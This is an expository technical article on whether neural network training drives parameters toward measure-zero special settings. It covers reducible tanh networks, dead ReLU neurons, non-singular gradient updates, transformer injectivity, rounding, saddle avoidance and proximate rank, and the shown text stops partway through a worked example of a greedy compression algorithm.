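# Why neural network training can favour special parameters that random choice would almost never produce

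## Network parameters, special parameters and measure zero

A neural network is a function whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases. Training adjusts these numbers until the network fits a set of examples. Some settings are special: two neurons compute the same thing, a neuron contributes nothing, or a weight matrix has a lower rank than its size allows. A random choice of weights would almost never produce such a setting. But training does not choose weights at random, and researchers have asked whether it leads networks towards special settings, how close they get, and by what means.

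### Parameters and training

In this literature, a *parameter* often means the full list of a network's weights and biases, treated as one point in a high-dimensional space. A model with two weights is a point in a plane, and a model with a billion weights is a point in a billion-dimensional space. Each point determines one function from inputs to outputs, though many points can determine the same function.

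Training usually starts from a random point and moves it. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly the network fits the training data. A common choice is the squared error, which Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, write as

L = (1/2K) Σ (yₖ* − yₖ)²

for K examples, where yₖ* is the correct output and yₖ the network's output. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and *gradient descent* repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples at each step, which saves computation and adds noise to the path. Theorists often study *gradient flow*, the smooth path that gradient descent approaches as its steps shrink. *Weight decay* adds a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises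 L + λ‖θ‖², where θ is the parameter, ‖θ‖² is the sum of its squared entries and λ is a small positive number.

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates weight decay with a model that has two weights, ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly. From the starting point (−1, 1), training moves the weights quickly to about (0, 2), where the loss is close to zero. Weight decay then moves them slowly along the line of perfect fits until they are almost equal, at about (1, 1), the pair on that line with the smallest sum of squares.

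### Measure zero and codimension

Pairs of equal weights form the diagonal line w₁ = w₂ in the plane. In the unit square, the points whose coordinates differ by at most ε form a strip around this diagonal with area 2ε − ε². That area shrinks to zero as ε does, so the part of the diagonal inside the square has area zero. A set has *measure zero* when boxes of arbitrarily small total volume can cover it. A random draw from any distribution with a density, such as a uniform or Gaussian, has probability zero of landing in a measure-zero set, or in any of finitely many such sets.

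The *codimension* of a set is the number of independent equations that define it, which is also how many fewer dimensions it has than the whole space. The diagonal is defined by one equation, so it has codimension 1. Adding the equation w₁ = 1 leaves a single point, with codimension 2. Any set of this kind with codimension 1 or more has measure zero, but its codimension still affects how likely a random point is to land near it. The chance of landing within a small distance ε of a flat set of codimension k is roughly proportional to εᵏ, so halving the distance halves the chance when the codimension is 1 and divides it by about a thousand when the codimension is 10.

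### Reducible parameters

Mathematicians have worked out the special parameters most completely for a very small architecture, with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of h neurons. Each neuron applies the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero. The network computes

f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ),

where neuron i has an incoming weight bᵢ, a bias cᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and d is the bias of the output. The parameter therefore has 3h + 1 entries.

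A parameter is *reducible* if a network with fewer hidden neurons can compute the same function. In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that a parameter is reducible exactly when at least one of four conditions holds. For each condition, Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, gives a step that removes one neuron without changing the function.

| Condition | Equations | Codimension | Step |
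|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron has zero outgoing weight | aᵢ = 0 | 1 | Delete the neuron |
| A neuron has zero incoming weight | bᵢ = 0 | 1 | Delete the neuron and add its constant output, aᵢ tanh(cᵢ), to d |
| Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias | bᵢ = bⱼ and cᵢ = cⱼ | 2 | Merge them into neuron i, with outgoing weight aᵢ + aⱼ |
| Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases | bᵢ = −bⱼ and cᵢ = −cⱼ | 2 | Merge them into neuron i, with outgoing weight aᵢ − aⱼ |

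Opposite neurons can merge because tanh is an odd function: tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

Each of Sussmann's conditions clearly makes a neuron redundant. The proof that no other kind of redundancy exists relies mainly on linear independence. *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this property. If several tanh neurons have non-zero incoming weights, and no two are identical or opposite in incoming weight and bias, then a weighted sum of their outputs is constant only when every coefficient is zero. Now suppose that a network satisfies none of Sussmann's conditions, yet a smaller network computes the same function. Subtracting one network from the other gives a sum of tanh terms and a constant that equals zero everywhere. By linear independence, every neuron of the larger network must then cancel against a matching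 neuron of the smaller one, which is impossible because the smaller network has too few neurons.

Each condition confines the parameter to a flat subspace. A network with 100 hidden neurons has 10,100 such subspaces: 100 for zero outgoing weights, 100 for zero incoming weights, and two for each of the 4,950 pairs of neurons, which could be identical or opposite. Because this number is finite, the reducible parameters together still have measure zero.

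The codimensions grow with the number of inputs and outputs. With n inputs and m outputs, a neuron has n incoming and m outgoing weights. Setting all its outgoing weights to zero takes m equations, setting all its incoming weights to zero takes n, and making two neurons identical or opposite takes n + 1. For a network with 28 by 28 pixel images as input and 10 outputs, these codimensions are 10, 784 and 785.

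### Rank, with a worked example

The *rank* of a parameter is the smallest number of hidden neurons that can compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts computes it by *lossless compression*, which applies the steps in the table until none applies. It first deletes neurons with zero incoming weight, then merges identical and opposite neurons, then deletes any merged neuron whose combined outgoing weight is zero. This takes little more computation than sorting the neurons by their incoming weights and biases.

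Consider a network with three hidden neurons and output bias d = 1:

| Neuron | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 3 has zero incoming weight, so its output is the constant 4 tanh(1) ≈ 3.046 whatever the input. Deleting it and adding the constant to d gives a new output bias of about 4.046. Neurons 1 and 2 have opposite incoming weights and biases, so they merge into one neuron with outgoing weight 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. What remains is

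f(x) ≈ 4.046 + 1.5 tanh(1.5x − 0.5).

At x = 1 the original network and the compressed one both give about 5.189. No further step applies, so the rank is 1.

If neuron 2 had an outgoing weight of 2 instead of 0.5, the merged neuron would have an outgoing weight of 0 and the rank would be 0. The network would then compute a constant, even though none of its three outgoing weights is 0.

The original parameter has ten entries and satisfies three equations: b₃ = 0, b₂ = −b₁ and c₂ = −c₁. An arbitrarily small change to the parameter can break these equations. For example, changing b₃ from 0 to 0.001 raises the rank from 1 to 2 but barely changes the function for moderate inputs. Exact rank therefore gives little information about weights that training has brought close to a special setting. Farrugia-Roberts also defines a proximate rank, which takes nearby parameters into account.

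*Losslessly Compressible Neural Network Parameters* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2024) describes the parameters of rank at most r as a union of linear subspaces. In the network with one input and one output, removing each further neuron requires at least one more equation to hold, so this union has codimension h − r. The word "rank" comes from linear algebra, and the two notions coincide in a linear network without biases. A 2 × 2 weight matrix with rows (p, q) and (s, t) has rank below 2 exactly when pt = qs. This single equation defines a set of codimension 1 in the four-dimensional space of all 2 × 2 matrices.

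### Symmetries and symmetric parameters

A *symmetry*, in the strict sense used in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), is a transformation of the parameter that leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, is a symmetry. In a tanh network, so is reversing the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together. These transformations come from the architecture and preserve the output at every parameter. For three tanh neurons there are 6 orderings and 8 choices of sign, so a typical parameter has 48 versions, itself included, that compute the same function.

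A *symmetric parameter* is one that some symmetry other than the identity leaves unchanged. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 leaves the parameter unchanged only if a₁ = a₂, b₁ = b₂ and c₁ = c₂, which is a set of codimension 3. A sign reversal leaves it unchanged only if aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are all zero, which is also a set of codimension 3. So almost no network of this kind has a symmetric parameter, even though all of them have symmetries.

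Symmetric parameters are also rarer than reducible ones. Bioli and colleagues prove that every non-trivial combination of swaps and sign reversals changes every irreducible parameter, so any parameter that is symmetric in this sense is reducible. But a reducible parameter need not be symmetric. The three-neuron network above is reducible, yet every swap or sign reversal changes its parameter, because neurons 1 and 2 have outgoing weights of different size and neuron 3 has non-zero entries.

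Networks with the ReLU activation, which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, have a different set of symmetries, because one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. As a result, two ReLU neurons can merge whenever the incoming weights and bias of one are a positive multiple of the other's. Such neurons also count as *clones*. This condition takes n equations, one fewer than equality requires, so mergeable pairs are slightly less exceptional in ReLU networks, but they still fill no volume.

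### Inactive ReLU neurons

By contrast, some kinds of degenerate ReLU network occupy nonzero volume in parameter space. Researchers call a ReLU neuron dead if it receives a negative signal on every training example and so outputs zero on all of them. *Fisher Simplicity in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks and Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) proves that small changes to any of a dead neuron's n + 2 parameters (its n incoming weights, its bias and its outgoing weight) do not affect the fit. The gradient of the loss with respect to these parameters is therefore zero, so fitting the data does not change them.

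Unlike Sussmann's conditions, which are equations, the conditions for a dead neuron are inequalities. Suppose the training inputs are −1, 0 and 1. The neuron ReLU(bx + c) is dead when c − b, c and c + b are all negative, which means c < −|b|. The pairs (b, c) that satisfy this inequality form a wedge covering a quarter of the plane. If b and c come independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the neuron is dead from the start with probability 1/4.

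The same holds for neurons with more inputs. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how each training example defines a hyperplane in the space of a neuron's incoming weights and bias. The hyperplanes cut this space into open sectors, one for each pattern of "on" and "off" across the examples. The sector in which the neuron is off for every example is also open, and a non-empty open set has positive volume.

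A dead neuron may still become active on inputs outside the training data, but deeper networks can contain neurons that are inactive on every possible input. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, point out that a neuron beyond the first hidden layer receives only non-negative inputs, because ReLU never outputs a negative number. If its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never activates. For a neuron with three incoming weights and a bias, each equally likely to be positive or negative, that happens with probability 1/16. Small changes to such a neuron's weights don't change the network's function. Grigsby and colleagues call this a hidden symmetry, because it is not one of the usual swaps and rescalings. In their experiments on randomly initialised networks, hidden symmetries became more likely with depth, and less likely as width and input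 dimension grew together.

Random initialisation already produces some dead neurons, so counting them after training is a poor way to show that training favours measure-zero sets. Training can add more. Sandbrink and colleagues trained small networks to imitate other networks, and in some of the failed runs a neuron's switching point had moved beyond the edge of the data.

### The claim about selection pressure

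Farrugia-Roberts notes that reducible parameters have measure zero, but adds in a footnote that they may still be relevant in practice because learning "exerts a non-random selection pressure". *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) makes the same remark and adds that reducible parameters are appealing solutions because they are parsimonious. This reason is incomplete because it doesn't explain how training would favour parsimony. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and a squared-error loss has no term for the number of neurons in use.

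"Selection pressure" can mean any tendency of the data, the loss or the training method to make special parameters, or parameters close to them, more common than under random choice. The claim then raises three questions: whether training reaches special parameters exactly, whether it comes unusually close to them, and what drives it there.

The answers can differ, as Musat's two-weight model shows. Under gradient flow, the difference w₁ − w₂ starts at −2 and shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is training time. It never reaches zero in finite time, so training never reaches the diagonal. But with λ = 0.01, its magnitude is below 0.0001 at t = 500. Weight decay alone shrinks the difference, which would stay at −2 if λ were zero.

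Neural network training also seems unlikely to land exactly on special parameters. Sandbrink and colleagues treat the chance of landing exactly on a saddle point of the loss as vanishingly small. *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* (Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under gradient flow, generic starting weights never lead to certain singular points, which correspond to disconnected subnetworks.

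Musat goes further and writes that singularities "should not worry us too much". The argument concerns parameters that fit the training data perfectly. Musat calls such a parameter singular if small changes to the weights cannot shift the network's outputs on the training examples in every direction. For a smooth network with at least as many weights as output values to fit, Musat proves that, for almost every choice of training targets, none of the perfect fits is singular. This is only a limited objection to the selection-pressure claim. A large network can contain a redundant neuron and still adjust its outputs freely through the others, so a reducible parameter need not be singular in this sense. The targets of most interest, such as those that a much smaller network generates, may also be among the exceptions. The theorem also does not limit how close training may come to a singular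 point.

Whether training comes unusually close to special parameters depends on how close random choice would come. Suppose a network has 100 neurons with one input each, and every incoming weight and bias is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. An average of about 0.5 pairs of neurons per network will agree to within 0.01 in both numbers, so finding such a pair in a trained network of this kind would be little evidence that training favours them. With ten inputs per neuron, the expected number of pairs that agree this closely in all eleven numbers falls below 10⁻¹⁸, so even one would need an explanation other than chance.

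Training may favour special parameters because of the shape of the set of functions that a network can compute. The best available fit may tend to be a function that a smaller network, or submodel, can also compute. *Do Neural Models Prefer Their Submodels?* (Ribot, Alexandr and Seigal, 2026) starts from the observation that trained models end up on or near submodels, and tests this explanation mathematically. Ribot and colleagues rule it out for networks with one hidden layer of at least two neurons. In these networks, a function that a narrower network can compute is a best fit to the target, even compared only with nearby functions, if and only if it is the target. This is because a spare neuron can switch on in many directions, at least one of which reduces any remaining error. They extend the result to several kinds of deeper network and find a few exceptions in a simplified form of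 attention, the component that lets language models relate different parts of a text. They conclude that the preference must mostly come from elsewhere, such as the dynamics of training. Their theorem does not rule out the explanation when a smaller network fits the data exactly, or when training includes a penalty such as weight decay, which depends on the weights as well as on the function they compute.

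## Why finite training does not land exactly on a measure-zero set

Training that starts from random weights and takes a finite number of gradient steps has probability zero of ending exactly on a special parameter. The proof needs four premises:

1. The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
2. Each update map, which takes the current parameter to the next one, is *non-singular*: it never squeezes a region with volume into a set without volume.
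3. Training takes finitely many steps.
4. The weights are real numbers, with unlimited precision.

Training ends in a measure-zero set S, such as the set of parameters with two identical neurons, only if the parameter was, one step earlier, at a point that the last update sends into S. Because the update is non-singular, such points also form a set of measure zero. The same argument applies to each earlier step, so the starting points that lead to S form a measure-zero set, which a draw from a density misses with probability one. The updates therefore preserve *absolute continuity*, which means that the distribution of the parameter still gives probability zero to every set of measure zero.

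The set S must not depend on the random draw. Otherwise, S could simply be the point where training ends, which always has measure zero. Sussmann's conditions for reducible parameters and the condition that a weight matrix has reduced rank both meet this requirement, because they depend only on the architecture. The argument also applies when training examples are chosen at random, because it holds for every possible sequence of them.

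### When an update map is non-singular

For gradient descent with step size η, the update map is G(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss. Its matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, is I − ηH, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of H measure how sharply the loss curves in n perpendicular directions, and the determinant of the Jacobian is

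det(I − ηH) = (1 − ηλ₁)(1 − ηλ₂) ⋯ (1 − ηλₙ).

The update multiplies the volume of a very small region by the absolute value of this determinant. The determinant is zero only where some curvature λᵢ equals 1/η.

The map can be non-singular even if the determinant is zero at some points, provided that these points have measure zero. *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) proves this by setting those points aside. Every other point has a small neighbourhood where the map has a smooth inverse. This inverse stretches small volumes by a bounded factor, so it sends measure-zero sets to measure-zero sets. Countably many of these neighbourhoods cover the remaining points, and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. The points that the map sends into S therefore have measure zero too.

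A one-weight example shows how the derivative of an update map can have an isolated zero without the map collapsing an interval to a point. With the loss θ²/2 − θ³/3 and step size 1, the update map is G(θ) = θ², whose derivative is zero only at θ = 0. The map sends at most two weights to any one value, so it cannot send a whole interval to a single point. For example, it sends only 2 and −2 to 4.

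A singular map needs a curvature of exactly 1/η throughout a region. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar give an example with the loss θ² outside the interval from −2 to 2 and 0.5θ⁴ − 3θ² + 8 inside it. Outside the interval the curvature is 2, so one update with step size η = 0.5 sends every weight there to exactly 0, a local maximum of the loss. With η = 0.25, the update only halves those weights, so they no longer all land on the same point.

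Musat and Boumal (2025) show in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* that such step sizes are rare for any loss with continuous second derivatives. At a fixed parameter θ, the determinant is a polynomial in η of degree at most n. It equals 1 when η = 0, so at most n step sizes can make it zero. The pairs (θ, η) with zero determinant therefore have measure zero, so for almost every η, the set of θ where the determinant is zero also has measure zero. This does not guarantee that a particular step size, such as 0.001, is good, but an arbitrarily small change can fix a bad one.

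### Language models and colliding prompts

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues apply the whole argument to transformers, the architecture behind most language models, in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025). A transformer takes a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector at each position. It predicts the next token from the vector at the last position. Two prompts *collide* if they produce exactly the same last vector. A model is *injective* if no two prompts collide, so that in principle the last vector identifies the prompt.

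The theorem applies to transformers with a finite vocabulary, a maximum prompt length, vectors with at least four entries and at least one attention head per block. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The network's components must also be *real-analytic*, which means that a convergent power series describes them near every point. The activation functions tanh and GELU are real-analytic, but ReLU is not. Under these assumptions, the trained model is injective with probability one. The result also covers stochastic gradient descent, even if an adversary chooses the examples for each step.

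The proof twice uses the fact that the zeros of a real-analytic function have measure zero unless the function is zero everywhere. For two different prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last vectors. This function is real-analytic in the parameter θ. Nikolaou and colleagues construct a parameter at which it is positive, for instance by giving the final tokens different embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) when those tokens differ. The parameters at which s and s′ collide therefore have measure zero. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so the parameters at which at least one pair collides also have measure zero.

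The determinant of the update map is also real-analytic. Nikolaou and colleagues show that it is positive when all parameters are zero and conclude that it is non-zero almost everywhere. Their result holds for every step size between 0 and 1, whereas Musat and Boumal's general result excludes an unspecified set of step sizes.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for collisions in six trained models and model families. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a collection of Python code, and compared the last vectors of about 5 billion pairs of prompts. They counted a distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none. For four of the models, the smallest distances between any two prompts' last vectors were as follows.

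| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

The other tests, on several sizes of GPT-2 and Gemma 3, also found no collisions. In a more demanding test on the smallest GPT-2 and a Gemma 3 model with a billion parameters, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose last vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

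These tests check whether different prompts produce the same vector. A network with two identical neurons (clones) in a wide layer can still give every prompt a different vector, so it would pass. Collisions come from other special parameters, such as exactly equal embeddings for two tokens, which make the model treat prompts that differ only in those tokens identically. The tests therefore support the theorem about prompts but do not show whether trained neurons are identical or nearly so. The proof is more general, because its second half, on the update map, applies to any measure-zero set, including the set of parameters with clones.

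The distances in the table grow with depth, but this need not mean that deeper layers separate prompts better. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured similar distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models. These also grew with depth, but mainly because the vectors became longer. After correction for length, they stayed roughly constant. The corrected distances also showed no systematic drift during the training of a small GPT-2 model. So training did not seem to move that model towards collisions, though it could still have made its neurons more similar to one another.

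### ReLU networks

Many networks use ReLU, which is not real-analytic at zero because it has a kink there. The kink is a single point and so has measure zero, but in a network with several layers, the input to a ReLU can be exactly zero throughout a whole region of parameter space. This happens, for example, when all the neurons in one layer are inactive throughout the region and the next layer has no biases.

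Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2025) solve this problem by working through the network layer by layer. In a region where a unit's input stays at a kink, the unit's output is constant, so the kink does no harm. They show that the boundaries of these regions, along with the other points where the function is not analytic, have measure zero. The loss is analytic on the rest of parameter space, and they use its Hessian there to prove that the update map is non-singular for almost every step size. The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or attention layers and *piecewise analytic* activations, such as ReLU, on any fixed data. It also covers stochastic gradient descent and step sizes that change on a schedule, because a composition of non-singular maps is non-singular. It does not cover recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights, although Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar conjecture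 that it extends to them.

Dead neurons are consistent with this theorem, because an update that leaves their weights where they are cannot flatten a region.

The argument also applies to training with weight decay. The penalty is a polynomial in the weights, so adding it to an analytic loss gives another analytic loss.

### Zero and copied starting weights

The argument can fail if the initial weights have no density. Suppose two neurons in the same layer start with identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights. Swapping them changes neither the parameter nor the loss, so both neurons have the same gradient. Gradient descent therefore updates them in the same way, and they stay identical throughout training.

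The tanh network f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ) computes a constant however long it trains if every aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ starts at zero. The derivative of the output with respect to aᵢ is tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), which is zero when bᵢ and cᵢ are zero. The derivatives with respect to bᵢ and cᵢ both contain the factor aᵢ, so they are zero too, and only the output bias d can change.

The common practice of initializing only the biases to zero also breaks the premise, strictly speaking, because the joint distribution of the weights and biases then has no density. The neurons still differ, though, because their incoming weights are random.

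Copied weights stay equal only if swapping the copies leaves the loss unchanged. Two tokens that start with the same input embedding usually separate, because they occur in different places in the training text and so receive different gradients. Hidden neurons in a fully connected layer, however, all receive the same inputs, and nothing in the data distinguishes one from another.

### Updates that set weights to zero

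Some training methods deliberately use singular updates. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which most connections are absent, which makes their computations easier to trace. After each step of AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent with weight decay, the method sets all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. Training starts with dense matrices and gradually reduces the number of non-zero weights. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

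If the method keeps the larger of two weights in absolute value and sets the other to zero, every point with |w₂| < |w₁| moves onto the line w₂ = 0. These points fill half the plane, so a single step moves a region of positive area onto a set of measure zero, and training reaches that set with positive probability. Some penalties on the weights produce exact zeros through a similar operation.

Limits on the size of weights can have the same effect. If a method replaces every weight above 1 with 1, it moves a whole interval of weights to a single value. Von Strauss's version of the injectivity theorem covers gradient descent and the related optimiser Adam, but excludes methods that clip weights or gradients, project parameters onto a chosen set, or train in low precision.

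### Rounding

Computers store numbers with finite precision, so a real network has only finitely many possible parameters, and any of them can have positive probability. For example, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 1/128 apart in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format common in language model training. Two weights drawn independently and uniformly from this interval round to the same number with probability about 1/128.

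Individual weights are therefore often equal, but at these odds, two neurons with ten inputs each have a probability of only about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ of agreeing in all their incoming weights and the bias. Rounding could still make two neurons identical if training brings them much closer together than the spacing between stored numbers, because they will then often round to the same values. If their outgoing weights also match, their gradients are equal, and ordinary gradient descent does not separate them again.

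Rounding also cancels small updates. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examines this effect in models that control robots from images and instructions. Rounding always returns a bfloat16 weight w to its old value when the change is smaller than |w|/512, which is about 0.003 for a weight of 1.5. Rounding cancelled between 79% and 99% of the updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and at least 96% at 10⁻⁵. A cancelled update leaves the weight where it was, so this effect does not draw the network towards a special setting.

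The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, whose numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0000001 apart. With this copy, at most 0.2% of the weights in the robot study stayed unchanged in a step. *PocketRL* (2026) describes a method that needs less memory. It stores the rounding error as a four-bit number and adds it to the next update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to alter the stored weight. Both methods make the stored weights behave more like real numbers, although the set of possible parameters remains finite.

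In searches for colliding prompts, rounding has caused collisions only when it was severe. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of trained models to eight or four bits and found no collisions. In Mistral-7B, four-bit rounding even increased the smallest distance in the final layer, from 1.136 to 1.748. Von Strauss instead rounded the internal vectors and found no collisions at eight bits and a modest number at four, mostly in deeper layers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity theorem from internal vectors to next-token probabilities. It also notes that real models use finite-precision numbers, unlike the models in the theorem.

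### Infinite training and saddle points

The result depends on training for only finitely many steps. For a single weight θ with loss θ²/2 and step size 0.1, each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so after 100 steps the weight is about 0.00003 times its starting value. After any finite number of steps, it is exactly zero only if it started there, but as the number of steps grows without limit, it converges to zero from every starting point.

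The same example shows that the finite-time result implies little about how close training gets to the set. If θ starts from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability that it lies within 0.0001 of zero is about 0.00008. After 100 steps, this probability is about 0.9998. The distribution still has a density, so the probability that θ is exactly zero is still zero.

However, infinite training does not lead to every measure-zero set. A *strict saddle* is a critical point at which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves that gradient descent with a small constant step size almost never converges to such a point from a random start. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2017) extends the result to several related methods. In this version, if no curvature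 of the loss exceeds L in absolute value and the step size is below 1/L, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to a strict saddle have measure zero.

Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the loss

f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2,

which has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at (0, 0). One step of size α multiplies x by 1 − α and replaces y by (1 + α)y − αy³. If y starts at exactly 0, it stays there, and training converges to the saddle. Any other starting value of y grows while it is small. With α = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0.001), the parameter comes within about 0.04 of the saddle after 35 steps, then turns away and converges to the minimum at (0, 1). A network that stops training at the wrong moment can therefore be close to a saddle, even though it would have left if training had continued.

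The proof starts with the geometry near a strict saddle. A path that stays near the saddle forever must lie on a surface of measure zero, because any displacement from this surface grows. Since the updates are non-singular, the starting points that lead onto the surface after any given number of steps also have measure zero. A countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so the same is true of all the starting points that ever lead onto it. The result therefore holds in the limit of infinite training, where absolute continuity can fail.

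Later work has removed most of the restrictions. Muşat and Boumal need no bound on the curvature and allow almost every constant step size. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (Muşat and Boumal, 2026) covers step sizes that shrink towards zero, even when the saddles are not isolated. Covering non-isolated saddles matters for neural networks because their saddles often form continuous families. For instance, rescaling the weights of an active ReLU neuron at one saddle gives another. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) shows that, with probability one, the limit points are local minima or non-strict saddles.

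Non-strict saddles, which have no direction of negative curvature, can attract training. Musat and Boumal give the example f(x) = x³, where the slope is zero at x = 0 but the loss is lower for negative x. With step size 0.1, gradient descent from x = 0.5 moves towards 0 ever more slowly and is still about 0.003 away after 1,000 steps. It converges to 0 and never reaches the negative side. The same happens from every nearby positive starting point, so these points fill an interval.

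A small linear network shows a special parameter that repels training and a measure-zero set that attracts it. Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024), in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*, consider two weights in series that should turn the input 1 into the output 1. The loss is

L = (1 − θ₁θ₂)²/2.

At the origin, both weights are zero, so the network's only path carries no signal. This special parameter is a strict saddle, and training does not converge to it from almost any starting point. The perfect fits, where θ₁θ₂ = 1, form two curves, which also have measure zero. With step size 0.4, gradient descent converges to points on these curves from a set of starting points with positive area. With a step size above 1, almost no starting point leads to a perfect fit, because the curvature across the curves is at least 2 everywhere and each step overshoots. So whether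 training converges to a set depends on the training method as well as the loss.

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) proves a related result for a broad class of networks, including some transformers. Under certain conditions on the architecture and step size, gradient descent from almost every starting point comes close to a critical point. Wang also proves that every critical point outside a certain measure-zero set is a global minimum of the loss, so a special parameter that is a critical point but not a global minimum must belong to that set.

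Training can converge to special parameters from random starts only if the starting points that lead to them form a set with positive volume. Special parameters that are minima or non-strict saddles can meet this condition. The noise in stochastic gradient descent can also hold training near some saddles that ordinary gradient descent would leave.

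## Measuring how close a network is to a special one

Finite training almost never ends exactly on a special parameter, so the claim that training favours such parameters has to mean that trained networks lie closer to them than randomly chosen networks do. Testing this requires a measure of distance and an estimate of how close randomly chosen networks tend to be.

### Proximate rank

For the tanh network f(x) = d + Σ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ), Farrugia-Roberts measures the distance between two parameters by the largest difference in any single weight or bias. The *proximate rank* of a parameter w at radius ε is the lowest rank of any parameter within that distance:

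prank(w, ε) = min { rank(u) : no entry of u differs from that of w by more than ε }.

If a network with 100 neurons has proximate rank 60 at ε = 0.01, then changing each weight by at most 0.01 can give a network whose function needs only 60 neurons.

For very small ε, the proximate rank equals the ordinary rank. It never rises as ε grows, and it is 0 once ε reaches the size of the largest weight, because the all-zero parameter is then within distance ε.

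Two parameters that compute the same function can have different proximate ranks. For example, suppose a network has two neurons, where neuron 1 has a = b = 0.02 and c = 0, and every entry of neuron 2 is zero. With ε = 0.01, the proximate rank is 0, because changing neuron 1 to a = b = 0.01 and neuron 2 to a = −0.01, b = 0.01 makes them cancel. If neuron 2 instead has an incoming weight of 0.05, the function is the same because the outgoing weight is still zero, but the neurons are too far apart to merge and the proximate rank is 1. Farrugia-Roberts proves that irreducible parameters with the same function always have the same proximate rank. They differ only by swaps and sign reversals, which do not affect distances.

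### A greedy upper bound

Farrugia-Roberts gives a fast algorithm that finds an upper bound on the proximate rank by relaxing the steps of lossless compression. An example is a network with d = 0 and the following six neurons, with ε = 0.1.

| Neuron | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.7 | −1.08 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.06 | −0.80 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 2.00 | −1.00 |
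| 6 | −0.50 | 2.05 | −0.96 |

None of Sussmann's conditions holds exactly, so the rank is 6. The algorithm has three steps:

1. It deletes neurons whose incoming weight is within ε of zero. This removes neuron 4.
2. It reverses the signs of neurons with negative incoming weights, so neuron 2 becomes (−0.7, 1.08, 0.46). It then goes down the list and adds each neuron to a group if its b and c are both within ε of those of the group's first member. Otherwise the neuron starts a new group. Neuron 2 joins neuron 1, neuron 3 starts its own group because its b is 0.16 away from that of neuron 1, and neurons 5 and 6 form a third group.
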